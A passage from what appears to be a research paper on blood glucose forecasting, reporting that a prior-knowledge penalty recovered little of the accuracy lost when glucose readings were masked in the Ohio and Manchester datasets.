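Here the prior recovered little of the accuracy lost to masking. In Ohio, masking raised the five-minute error from 5.9 to 13.7 mg/dL, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.2. In Manchester, masking raised the error from 6.6 to 8.5 and the penalty reduced it to 8.2, but the mean absolute error was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. SEANN's priors covered every input with missing values, whereas these priors concerned insulin and carbohydrate, and the masked values were glucose readings. The penalty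 could correct the direction of the insulin effect, but it provided almost no information about how to predict the next glucose reading from the last.
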